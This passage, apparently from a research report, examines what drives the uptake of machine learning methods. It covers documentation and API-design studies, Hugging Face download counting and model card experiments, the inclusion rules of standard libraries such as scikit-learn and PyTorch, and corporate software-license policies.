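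The table shows a far larger saving from documentation when type declarations are present, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). With about six students in each group, one or two fast programmers can change an average a great deal. The paper's abstract nonetheless concludes that documentation helps far more with type declarations.

Longer documentation isn't always better. Dekel and Herbsleb built a tool that highlights the critical parts of existing documentation while a programmer works. According to Endrikat and colleagues' account of the study, people with the tool were significantly more likely to solve four of the five tasks. Those without it had access to the same information but tended to overlook it. Maalej and Robillard found that 40% to 50% of the content in the documentation of two large APIs was of little value, which makes the important parts harder to find.

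### Experiments on the design of an API

Developers can also make a library easier to learn by changing its functions. Ellis, Stylos and Myers (2007) studied a common design called the factory pattern. Programmers normally create an object, such as a connection to a server, with a single command called a constructor. With a factory, they first have to find another piece of code that creates the object for them. Designers like factories because they can later change how objects are created without affecting anyone else's code.

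Expert Java programmers in this study were much slower with factories than with constructors. One task took them about 20 minutes with a factory and 9.5 minutes with a constructor. Another took 7 minutes 10 seconds with a factory and 1 minute 20 seconds with a constructor. When the researchers asked the programmers to design an API on blank paper, nobody chose a factory. In *Asking and Answering Questions about Unfamiliar APIs*, Duala-Ekoko and Robillard cite the study as finding a significant difference in time.

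*Factory design pattern and usability*, a post on Microsoft's developer site, suggests why factories can make an API harder to use. Many programmers learn by creating an object and letting the editor list what they can do with it. A factory prevents them from creating the object directly, so they don't see the list.

Stylos and Clarke (2007) found that professional programmers were less effective when a constructor required all the information an object needs, according to the abstract reprinted by Wilson (2011) in *Usability Implications of Requiring Parameters in Objects' Constructors*. Programmers preferred to create an empty object and fill in its details afterward. Stylos and Clarke had expected the requirement to help, because programmers would know what to supply.

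The location of a function matters too. Java's email library puts the function for sending a message in a separate object called Transport, though a programmer might expect it to be attached to the message. Stylos and Myers (2008) found in a small lab study that programmers were 2.4 to 11.2 times faster when a function was where they expected it.

These ratios are much larger than the effects of documentation, but they come from short tasks built around a single obstacle. In the task where factories made programmers more than five times slower, the delay was less than six minutes. An engineer who spends three days integrating a method would hardly notice a delay that short, although a library with dozens of such obstacles could waste a lot of time.

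A good example can also make up for an awkward design. Users of Transformers, a standard library for language models, usually load a model through something very like a factory. The library has become popular anyway, probably because they can copy the one line they need. Robillard and DeLine's interviews support this explanation, because developers found a difficult API easier when the documentation matched common goals to the right functions.

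Those developers also expected APIs for the same kind of work to look alike, and were confused when they didn't. A new training method should therefore be easier to learn if its functions have the same names and take the same inputs as those in a library people already know.

### Mistakes that go unnoticed

When a security API is easy to misuse, developers can leave their apps open to attack. Apps use the TLS protocol, or its predecessor SSL, to encrypt connections and verify the server's identity. Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 8.0% misused these protocols in ways that let an attacker intercept the connection. In a later study of iPhone apps, the figure was 9.7%.

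An app that skips the identity check still connects and shows the right content, so its developer has no reason to suspect a problem. Some of the iPhone libraries left the check off by default. For those libraries, changing the default would protect people who never read the documentation. These figures measure how common the mistakes are, but they can't show how many of them better documentation would have prevented.

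Designs that prevent mistakes may also be harder to learn. Java's security guidelines encourage objects that can't be changed after they are created, so programmers have to supply all the details at the start. In Stylos and Clarke's experiment, this requirement made people less effective.

Machine learning code often fails silently. If an engineer scales the input data differently from the authors, the program usually still runs but produces a slightly worse model. The engineer may then decide that the method doesn't work. So besides making a method harder to learn, poor documentation can lower p, the chance that the method works for its user. Releasing the expected output for a few inputs would help both people and the AI agents that rebuild papers catch such mistakes.

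### Why code documentation mattered little in a reproduction study

These results seem to conflict with Gundersen and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of code documentation does not matter for reproducing AI papers. Their evidence was weak, but even a much larger study of reproduction might find only a small effect, because people reproducing a paper have different needs from people who want to apply its method.

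Someone rerunning an experiment can learn the method's purpose and the experimental setup from the paper, and can check their result against the reported one. An engineer with new data has to convert the data to the right format, choose settings that the authors never tested, and decide whether a disappointing result is due to the method or to a mistake. Microsoft's developers complained most about missing answers to high-level questions like these, and a paper answers many of them for someone reproducing its results but few for the engineer.

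The time allowed also affects the comparison. Gundersen and colleagues gave themselves up to 40 hours per paper and recorded whether they succeeded, so their results would not show an afternoon lost to a bad README. In the experiment by Endrikat and colleagues, nine of the 12 students without documentation still finished within about three hours by reading the source code. If that experiment had allowed 40 hours and recorded only whether students succeeded, it might have found no effect of documentation.

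The conflict may arise because reproducers know the subject and so need less documentation. Experience in general doesn't seem to make the difference. Robillard and DeLine found that years of professional experience did not predict how severe developers considered any of the obstacles, and Uddin and Robillard found no significant difference between the more and less experienced halves of their respondents. However, Meng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which knowing the field that an API serves, such as online retail, made the API much easier to learn. A machine learning researcher knows why the test data must stay separate from the training data, while a web developer who is adding a model to a product may not.

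Reproducers and practitioners may also read differently. Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert describe three styles of learning an API, taken from earlier work by Clarke. Systematic developers try to understand the whole API before they start on a task. Opportunistic developers begin coding at once and look for an example to adapt, and pragmatic developers mix the two. People who rebuild an experiment from a paper have to be fairly systematic, since they must read the paper first. An engineer comparing several methods in a week has good reason to be opportunistic.

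Opportunistic readers tend to skip pages that explain concepts, so the revised documentation in the parcel experiment placed explanations next to the tasks and code they concerned. For a machine learning method, the equivalent would be a script that loads the user's own data, with comments on the settings most likely to need changing. A script that only reproduces the paper's main results is more useful to someone replicating the paper.

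### From finished tasks to uptake

The earlier invented example shows how poor documentation might change an engineer's decision. With official code, the engineer expected a benefit of 14 days (a 0.7 chance of 20 days) for 7 days of work, 2 of them spent learning the method. If poor documentation triples the learning time to 6 days, the total work rises to 11 days, and the method is still worth trying. If it instead leads to mistakes that lower the chance of success to 0.5, the expected benefit falls to 10 days, which is still more than 7. If it does both, the engineer expects 10 days of benefit for 11 days of work, and the method is no longer worth trying.

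Documentation should matter more when people can choose between similar methods. If two methods offer the same benefit but one takes four days longer to learn, an engineer will pick the easier one, even if both are worth trying. The IBM respondents who called a documentation problem a blocker made this kind of choice when they moved to another API. Better documentation may therefore shift users from one method to another without increasing the total number who use methods of that type.

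Documentation probably matters most soon after release. Parnin and colleagues found that questions and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow covered 87% of the classes, or types of object, in the Android API. Users of popular software explain much of it to each other in this way. The first users of a new method have only what its authors wrote, and if they give up, nobody will be there to answer later users' questions.

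## Downloads and reuse of pretrained models on public hubs

When authors upload a trained model to a hub, users can load it with standard code and avoid much of the work of rebuilding the method and learning how to use it. Hugging Face runs the largest hub and publishes a download count for every model on it. These counts cover far more methods than any survey could, but they are only a rough measure of use, and most research based on them is correlational.

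### Loading a model

Transformers is the most common library for models on the hub, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Its users load a model by passing the model's name to the function from_pretrained. The function first downloads a small configuration file, usually config.json, which gives the type of network and its dimensions. It builds the network using the code for that type in the user's copy of the library. Then it downloads the weights, loads them into the network and keeps a copy on disk for next time.

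A repository of training scripts leaves most of this work to the user.

| Step | Model on a hub, with library support | Repository of training scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Install software | One standard library, which the user may already have | The versions the authors used, which may clash with newer software |
| Prepare data | Only the user's own inputs | Find the training data, clean it and split it as the authors did |
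| Train | Nothing to do | Hours to weeks of computing, with settings that may be missing |
| Check the result | Run the example on the model card | Compare the final score with the paper's; a mismatch could come from any earlier step |
| Try a rival model | Change the name in the call | Start again with another repository |

The left-hand column applies only if the library already contains code for that type of network. Otherwise, the authors have to persuade the library's maintainers to add it, or upload their own code with the weights and hope that users trust it enough to run it.

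When models are quick to load, it is reasonable to try methods that probably won't help much. In another invented example, a method would save an engineer 4 days of work and has a 50% chance of suiting the problem, so the expected saving is 2 days. If finding out whether it suits the problem takes 3 days with the training scripts, the method isn't worth trying. If loading and testing a hub model takes half a day, and integrating it takes 1 more day if the test succeeds, the expected time spent is 1 day and the method is worth trying. Hub release should therefore increase trials more than lasting uses, and every trial adds to the download count.

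### How engineers choose a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, contacted 100 of the hub's most prolific contributors and interviewed the 12 who responded. The engineers described similar routines, in which they decide whether an existing model could do the job, pick candidates, adapt and test them on their own task, and deploy the best one. Most fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data, so using a hub model shortens training but doesn't always eliminate it.

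All 12 engineers in a study by Jiang and colleagues preferred models from a hub to models from GitHub projects, even when they had found the architecture in a paper. One called Hugging Face models "plug and play", and the engineers saw little point in spending a long time on somebody else's scripts. This directly supports the idea that packaging affects which methods people use. However, the engineers had each uploaded at least four models to Hugging Face before they were recruited, so they were likely to favor it.

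Most of the engineers also used popularity as a guide, taking a high download count as a sign that other people trusted a model. A model with an early lead in downloads can therefore extend that lead without being better or easier to use. The engineers also commonly picked models from companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expected those companies to have cleaned their data carefully.

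Ten of the 12 engineers complained about missing details, such as the training data or the license, and nine said that models often performed differently than claimed. Some had followed all the published steps on the same hardware and still got different results. Three mentioned security or privacy risks. Only one said that models were hard to find, and one said that new users struggle to know what a model is for.

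Some models were very popular despite missing documentation. In August 2022, the ninth most downloaded model on the hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT, had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

### The model card experiment

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the hub on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. They received 90.5% of the downloads, and almost 13 times as many per model as the rest. However, developers with many users have more reason to write a card, so the gap is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

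The model cards often left out the information new users need most. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. About a quarter of the sections on uses gave practical guidance, such as installation steps or usage examples.

To test whether model cards increase downloads, the team added new cards to 42 models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The models were all created in 2021 or 2022 and were among the 5,000 most downloaded. One author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also randomly selected 92 control models from those that met the same conditions.

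The team divided each model's downloads by that model's earlier average, so that a few giants could not dominate the result. It then estimated the effect as a difference in differences:

effect = change in models that received cards − change in control models

Subtracting the controls removes anything that affected all the models at once, such as growth in the number of users.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval | Change in control models |
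|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | Not significant |

The difference from the controls was statistically significant in the second batch (p = 0.01) but negligible in the first.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because it fell in the weeks after the upload. But Thanksgiving was on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models would also have lost downloads over the holiday.

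The two batches differ by more than chance would usually produce if cards had the same effect in both (z is about 2.8), so they are hard to combine. Weighting each batch by its number of models gives an average rise of about 12%, before subtracting the controls. Weighting by precision, which favors the first batch, gives about 3%. The first batch alone is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on models of this kind in the first three weeks.

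The effect on a new model could be larger. All 42 models were already popular, and many of their downloads probably came from existing programs, which load the model whatever its card contains. A new model has no such programs, so nearly all its downloads depend on people deciding to try it. On the other hand, few people see the card of an obscure model. For a popular model, even a few percent more downloads would justify spending 40 minutes on a card. The experiment is better evidence than any correlation between documentation and popularity, but it is small, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomized studies.

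### Features of popular models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared popular and unpopular models in much the same way as Fan and colleagues had compared GitHub repositories. They collected their data in February 2026 and kept 66,909 models that were at least six months old and 300 MiB, with at least two likes (users' clicks of approval). The likes requirement removed 93% of the models that met the other two conditions, so the results describe models that had already attracted some attention.

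The top 10% of models by monthly downloads had a median of 451 words in their model cards, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and to papers. None of these differences was large. The biggest Cliff's delta was 0.30, so many unpopular models have longer cards than many popular ones. A classifier that combined 26 features separated the two groups better, ranking a random popular model above a random unpopular one 86% of the time. Its accuracy usually fell when it was trained on one kind of developer or subject area and tested on another, so features that predict popularity in one group may not predict it in others.

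Models with a configuration file, a named library or support for a second framework also had more downloads. The differences in downloads were small, and those in likes were negligible. Wu and colleagues suggest that these features make a model easier for software to find and load, which would help uptake. Another possible explanation is that they affect whether the hub counts a download.

### What the download counter records

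Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for particular files, by default config.json and a few similar ones. A model may consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would exaggerate its use. Each library can specify a different file to count.

A model can appear to have no users if it lacks the file whose downloads the hub counts. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* lists this among the common causes, along with custom code that fetches the weights but skips that file. Hugging Face staff sometimes correct the problem. In *Ensure download stats work*, for example, nielsr proposed a change to a model's repository, with a matching change to Hugging Face's own code, so that downloads would register. After such a fix, a researcher who saw only the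 download counts might conclude that the model had suddenly become popular.

The counter can also overstate use. It includes HEAD requests, which return information about a file without downloading it, so a program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can add a download. Automated tests add many more. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, test it by loading a small model called OPT-125M, so that model is downloaded steadily although few people use it.

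In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to try to remove this traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their analyses, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models receive a lot of traffic from outdated software. This second rule also excludes downloads by people who have relied on the same model for years, even though such sustained use is clear evidence of uptake.

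Download totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. These figures are too far apart to be counts of the same thing, even though the use of open models has grown quickly and Alibaba's total may include other sites.

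Likes avoid the automated traffic but measure approval more than use. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between the ranking of models by downloads and by likes. One reason may be that people use quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, but like the original models. Quantized models made up 31% of the models with few likes and 15% of those with many, but were about equally common among models with few and many downloads.

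### How concentrated downloads are

A small share of the models on Hugging Face receives nearly all the downloads. *The AI Community Building the Future?*, an earlier study of 348,181 models, found that over 70% had no downloads and that 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about Hugging Face's summer report, reports that the hub had 2.96 million models by the end of July 2026 and that 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads. About 86% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

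A small group of models accounts for about half of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found that the resulting 2,875 different models received 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently by confusing the weekly number of models with the total.

The share of little-used models is less certain than these reports suggest. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, but the summer 2026 figures imply about 426,000. The number is unlikely to have halved in a year, so the reports' counting methods probably differ.

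Most of the models in the long tail were never meant for the public. People store unfinished versions and class exercises on the hub, and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) notes that some researchers may use it for version control. The 86% is therefore not a good estimate of the chance that a method's release will fail, but it does show that uploading weights is far from enough to attract users.

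According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Authors who add a usable model card or library support a few months after release may find that most potential users have moved on.

Acknowledgments in code are also concentrated. They are better evidence of reuse than downloads, because a person had to write each one. Many of the most acknowledged repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues found hold foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. Their developers had released the weights but not always the training code or data, which suggests that many researchers can build on a model without being able to retrain it. However, foundation models cost the most to train, so weights matter more for them than for small models that anyone could easily train.

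### Whether hub release speeds uptake

A developer's fame could explain both a model's high downloads and its library support. When a large company releases a model, maintainers of popular libraries have good reason to support it immediately, and engineers are already waiting to try it. Its downloads would be high even if loading it took some effort.

However, developers don't have to be famous to get many downloads. Under the one-year rule, an individual user called Bingsu has the third-largest share of all downloads since 2020, with 5.3%, behind Google (6.5%) and the makers of Stable Diffusion (5.4%). Nearly all of Bingsu's share comes from two repositories of models for finding objects in images, probably because an add-on for image generators downloads the files automatically. If so, being included in a widely used tool brought Bingsu more downloads than most well-known laboratories receive,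 although many of the tool's users may not know that they use the models.

Repackaged models help separate the effect of packaging on downloads from the effect of fame. Some groups convert another developer's model to a smaller or more convenient format. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The first alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded of the original developers. The repackagers did not develop or train the models, so demand for their versions must come largely from the format, or from apps that direct users to those copies. This is good evidence that convenience affects which version of a model people download, but weaker evidence that it affects total use, because some of those people would otherwise have used the original.

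A checkpoint can also become popular without spreading the method behind it. Users of a trained model would not notice that it was trained with a new optimizer (a rule for adjusting the weights during training), and an engineer needs the optimizer's code to apply it to another model. Hub release is therefore much better suited to methods whose value lies in a particular trained model, such as a speech recognizer or a safety classifier, than to training procedures.

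Longpre and colleagues had people label the most downloaded models by the methods used to make them, which gives a rough view of how training methods spread.

| Method | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of a model or a small addition to it | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers | 0.1% | 4.1% |

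These shares show growing demand for models made with each method, but not how many teams can apply it. One team's popular reinforcement learning model could account for millions of downloads, while thousands of engineers fine-tune models privately and never upload them.

Comparing the same models before and after they gain library support would be a stronger test of whether easier loading increases use, because the method, authors and weights stay the same. The weekly download histories that Longpre and colleagues released could supply much of the data. But library support can change which file the hub counts, so the download count might jump immediately even if nobody new used the model. Researchers would need to apply one counting rule throughout, or use a measure that the change doesn't affect, such as the number of new models that other people build from the original.

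They would also need a control group, because maintainers are more likely to add a model when interest in it is already growing. A good control group would be models that the maintainers had accepted but whose support had not yet been released. These models would have passed the same selection, and the delay would often depend on the library's release schedule rather than the model. If downloads and derived models rose only after support was released, easier loading would be the likely cause.

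## Which methods standard libraries accept

A method is easy to try once it is in a standard library, but the library's maintainers choose which methods to add, and most of their published rules favor methods that are already popular. Library support is therefore partly a result of uptake and may also be a cause of it.

### The published rules

Scikit-learn, a Python library of general machine learning methods such as regression and clustering, has the strictest numerical rule. In February 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions* gave a rule of thumb that a new algorithm should have been published at least three years ago, have at least 200 citations, and be widely used and useful. The maintainers also consider techniques, such as faster approximations, that clearly improve a widely used method.

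A new algorithm also has to fit scikit-learn's interface, where users train every model by calling a function named fit, then apply it by calling predict or transform. The maintainers expect a new algorithm to outperform the library's existing methods in at least some areas.

An early version of the scikit-learn page had the same thresholds, but meeting them may no longer be enough. Gaël Varoquaux (2023), a maintainer, told a would-be contributor that the bar was now "even harder" because the project was prioritizing documentation and support for data tables over new algorithms.

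PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, has no citation threshold. According to its contribution guide, since marked as deprecated, PyTorch generally turns down algorithms from recent research unless there is overwhelming evidence that the results are ground-breaking and the method will become a standard. Use in peer-reviewed papers or support in other libraries strengthens the case for including a method. *The PyTorch Contribution Process* (Subramanian, 2023), a newer draft, leaves decisions to the maintainers of each part of the library and also sets no citation threshold.

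TorchVision, PyTorch's computer vision library, requires a new model's results to be reproduced. In *Model contrib guidelines*, jdsgomes and Vryniotis tell contributors to agree on a new model with the maintainers before writing any code. Contributors then have to implement the model, train it and come close to the paper's accuracy. The maintainers train it again and release their own weights. An accepted model has therefore been successfully reproduced twice, which should raise p, the chance that it works for an engineer. TorchVision still referred contributors to these rules in version 0.24.1.

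Captum, a library of methods for explaining the outputs of PyTorch models, has a much lower threshold of 20 citations or 100 GitHub forks. Its maintainers may waive this if a method has strong benchmark results, has a sound theoretical basis or works on many kinds of model. They point out that the field has no general measure of how good an explanation method is, which makes any evaluation subjective.

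### Why maintainers are selective

Every added method needs tests, documentation and bug fixes for as long as the library exists. scikit-learn's core developers do much of this work in their free time, often after the method's original author has lost interest. They say that complexity grows faster than the number of features. Once PyTorch's maintainers merge a contribution, they are all responsible for it. Captum's maintainers say that too many experimental methods would overwhelm new users.

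Maintainers can check a paper's citations against a threshold in a minute, but rebuilding its method to test it can take weeks. Although citations are a poor guide to whether a method works, they better indicate how many people might want it, which matters to volunteers deciding what to maintain.

Clear rules can also help contributors. PyTorch added its warning about recent research so that people would check with the maintainers before coding, according to PyTorch's *add note to Contribution Guide around recently released research*. TorchVision had no written policy for new models until its guidelines came out. In Datumbox's *The journey of Modernizing TorchVision*, a TorchVision developer says the new policy helped bring in many large contributions.

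AI agents now make implementations much easier to write, but that may not help a method get into a library. scikit-learn is short of code reviewers, and people using agents could submit proposals faster than volunteers can read them.

### The circle between citations and inclusion

A method needs citations to get into scikit-learn, and inclusion probably brings it more citations by making it easier to use. This favors methods that are well cited early on.

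Suppose two methods work equally well, but one comes from a famous group and receives 70 citations a year while the other receives 25. The first qualifies for the library after three years and the second after eight. If inclusion doubles a method's citation rate, the first has 910 citations after eight years (3 × 70 + 5 × 140), while the second has 200. Without the library, the first would have had 560, so inclusion widens its lead from 2.8 times to about 4.6 times.

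The true effect of inclusion could be much smaller than a doubling. People who use a method through a library may cite the library instead of the original paper, or cite nothing. Inclusion could then greatly increase a method's use without raising its citation count.

Releasing code is unlikely to get an ordinary paper over scikit-learn's threshold of 200 citations. In Frachtenberg's sample of computer systems papers, the median paper with artifacts had 25 citations after 42 months. Even if releasing artifacts caused the entire 34% citation advantage in that study, it would bring a paper up to the threshold only if the paper would otherwise have had about 150 to 200 citations.

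To measure the effect of inclusion, researchers could compare accepted methods with equally popular ones that scikit-learn left out because they didn't fit its interface. For example, the project removed hidden Markov models, a common method for analyzing sequences, because predicting sequences would have required a different design. If citations to the accepted methods rose after inclusion but citations to the excluded ones did not, library support would be the likely cause.

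### One refusal and two acceptances

*Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling* (Sugiyama and Borgwardt, 2013) introduced a simple way to find unusual data points. The user draws a small random sample, of perhaps 20 points, and scores every other point by its distance to the nearest point in the sample. In the paper's comparison across many datasets, this method was faster and more effective than leading methods.

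In November 2017, Orges Leka offered on the scikit-learn mailing list to implement a method that detects outliers by sampling. Varoquaux (2017) replied, in *Rapid Outlier Detection via Sampling*, that the paper describing the method had only 33 citations and would need many more. He suggested scikit-learn-contrib, a collection of packages compatible with the library, and didn't discuss how well the method worked.

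Scikit-learn refused the method even though it had official code. The code was written in C, with a version for the statistics language R, and had 32 GitHub stars and no changes after March 2016, according to *Rapid computation of distance-based outlierness scores via sampling*, its page on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. A third party, Tamamori, eventually wrote a Python implementation, *Outlier detection based on Sampling (SP)*, for PyOD, a library of outlier detection methods. The refusal probably made little difference to experienced programmers, who could write such a simple method themselves in a few lines.

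HDBSCAN, a clustering method, was available in a companion package for years before scikit-learn accepted it. It builds on DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough neighbors within a chosen distance. HDBSCAN tries many distances and keeps the most stable clusters, so it can find both dense and sparse ones. *hdbscan* (McInnes et al., 2017) described a Python package for the method. The package became part of scikit-learn-contrib, and in 2023 scikit-learn 1.3 added its own version, without some of the original package's features.

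The two versions also define the min_samples setting differently. It includes the point itself in scikit-learn but not in the companion package, so a user who switches to scikit-learn has to add one to get the same results. Copying the old value may produce different clusters without an error message.

PyTorch accepted an optimizer called Muon much sooner than scikit-learn's three-year rule would have allowed. *Add Muon Optimizer to contrib* (leloykun, 2024) proposed it in November 2024 for the contributed section of Optax, another library of optimizers. PyTorch included Muon by version 2.9, released in October 2025.

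Use by a large company probably helped Muon get into PyTorch. PyTorch's documentation page for Muon cites both the original description and a report on large-scale training from the Chinese lab Moonshot. PyTorch also offers Moonshot's way of scaling the learning rate, which lets people keep the settings they had tuned for AdamW, a widely used optimizer. The maintainers of torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models, advertised for someone to contribute Muon, along with tests and training logs comparing it with AdamW. A method can therefore skip the usual wait, but probably only if a well-known team adopts it early.

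### Routes around the core library

A method can work with a library without being included in it. Tools in scikit-learn, such as its search for the best settings, accept any model with the expected functions. PyTorch users can likewise switch to an optimizer from outside the library, usually by changing a line or two.

scikit-learn-contrib gathers companion packages of this kind and recommends itself for new algorithms from conferences such as ICML. It has no citation requirement. A package needs an open-source license, documentation and tests, and has to pass an automatic check that it follows the interface. The project expects to accept qualifying packages within a few days, compared with weeks or months of review for scikit-learn itself. In practice it may take longer, since Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / scikit-learn-contrib / scikit-learn-contrib issue stats* gives an average of nine months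 to close an issue, though not every issue is a request to join.

Developers of a companion package have to keep up with every change to the main library. The scikit-learn release that added HDBSCAN also changed some functions that the companion HDBSCAN package relied on, and the package stopped working for some users. McInnes had to repair it within days (scikit-learn-contrib, 2023). PyOD's code for the refused outlier method has to look for one function in two places, depending on the user's version of scikit-learn. Popularity adds to the work, and by September 2025 the HDBSCAN package had 373 open issues on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms.

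Third parties maintain collections of methods too, which spares the authors this work. pytorch-optimizer offers 129 optimizers in one package. Users still have to check the licenses, because a few forbid commercial use. Users also rely on the maintainers to keep working on the collection. An older collection of the same name had no code changes or issue activity in the 90 days before Ecosyste.ms checked it in August 2025.

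Authors can also let users load code directly from a hub. PyTorch has a function that downloads a GitHub repository and runs the code in it, and TorchVision's guidelines suggest this route for models that don't belong in the library. Transformers runs code uploaded with a model only if users turn on the trust_remote_code option. No maintainer has to approve code released this way, so authors can release a method on the day they publish the paper.

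| Route | Cost to the author | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Core library | Years of waiting, then a long review | A long wait, then very little work |
| Companion package | Tests, documentation and repairs whenever the main library changes | One more package, which may break after an update |
| Third-party collection | Almost no work, but little control over the implementation | Checking the license and whether the code matches the paper |
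| Code loaded from a hub | Arranging the code in the expected form and keeping it working | Running unreviewed code, which may change unless the user fixes the version |

A companion package is the best of these options for most new methods. It reduces the work of learning and integrating a method (L and I) almost as much as inclusion in the core library would, and it is available while people are still interested in the paper. It can also build the record of use that maintainers look for, as it probably did for HDBSCAN.

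Coding assistants may also favor established libraries. A language model's training data contains far more code that uses scikit-learn than code that uses a package released last month, so the model may suggest scikit-learn unless the user names the new package. A standard interface should reduce this disadvantage, because an assistant that can already call fit and predict needs little else from the package's README. Researchers could test for this bias by giving assistants tasks for which a companion package has the better method, then counting how often they choose it with and without web search.

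## Licenses that companies can and cannot use

An engineer can download most public releases in minutes, but the company may have no right to use them. The model of the decision to try a method includes legal clearance as K. In the earlier invented example, the engineer expected 14 days of benefit for 7 days of work, so another 8 days of legal review would make the method not worth trying. If the company bans the license, no benefit is large enough to make the method worth trying.

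### What each kind of license allows

Copyright protects code automatically, even after it is published. Without a license, nobody else may copy, distribute or adapt the code, according to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*. However, GitHub's terms of service let other users view and fork a public repository. Copyright law also has exceptions that may cover some other uses, according to *No License*, a page on GitHub's site about choosing licenses.

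| Terms | Examples | What a company may do |
|---|---|---|
| No license | | View the code and fork it on GitHub; most other uses need the owner's permission |
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD | Use, change and sell it, if copies keep the license text and copyright notices |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Use, change and sell it, but share the source code under the same license when distributing the program (GPL) or letting people use a modified version over a network (AGPL) |
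| Non-commercial or research-only | CC BY-NC | Use it only for non-commercial purposes, which may exclude everything a company does |
| Use-restricted | Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), Llama licenses | Usually build products on it, except for banned uses, and often pass the restrictions on to others |

A single release can have different terms for its code, weights and data. Software licenses fit code well, but their effect on weights is less clear. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is uncertain whether weights legally count as a copy of the training data or as a work derived from it. If they count as either, the data's license could also bind people who use only the weights. In addition, whoever publishes a dataset may not own the text or images in it.

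### Two published company policies

Google's published rules for using other people's code ban anything under a non-commercial license, even for research, because Google regards everything it does as commercial. Engineers must keep GPL code out of products that Google delivers to customers. Any license missing from Google's lists needs separate approval for each use, so a custom license creates work for every team at Google that wants the code.

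Google also bans AGPL code. Its *AGPL Policy* explains that its main products, such as Search and Gmail, are services people use over a network. Google fears that if an engineer accidentally built one of these products on AGPL code, the company could have to publish the product's source code. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* tells engineers to assume they can't use AGPL code either, although the company has approved a few exceptions.

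In *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, DeVault (2020) argues that Google misreads the AGPL. If Google Maps stored its data in an AGPL database, he writes, Google would have to publish its changes to the database but not the code for Maps. Even if he is right, Google's engineers still have to follow the policy, so an author who chose the AGPL would lose them as users. The author could offer Google a separate license, and Google notes that it has alternative licenses for some AGPL code.

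These policies are direct evidence that a license can prevent uptake however good the method is. But both companies are large and have staff who check licenses, while a startup may never check them.

### How many releases have usable terms

Most public code has no license. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) looked for license files in 131 million software projects and found that 83% had never had one. The search missed licenses that appear only inside source files, and many of the projects are small or abandoned. An earlier study they cite found that only 10.5% of GitHub projects with over 1,000 stars had no license. University code is closer to the overall figure. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025) found no explicit license in over 70% of repositories from the University of California, though GitHub's license detector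 may have missed some licenses.

Missing licenses are common on Hugging Face too. *The AI Community Building the Future?* reports that 65% of models and 72% of datasets had none. The largest count comes from Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, who collected data on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets in April 2025. Their totals imply that about 63% of the models and 75% of the datasets had no license label. The rest had these terms:

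| License label | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive or public domain | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Machine learning licenses, often with use restrictions | 19.0% | 9.2% |
| Non-commercial | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Copyleft or similar | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| No modifications allowed, or unclear | 13.6% | 7.7% |

Companies can use a larger share of popular models. Of the top 500 models examined in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% had permissive licenses, and about 21% had a license or separate policy that restricted certain uses.

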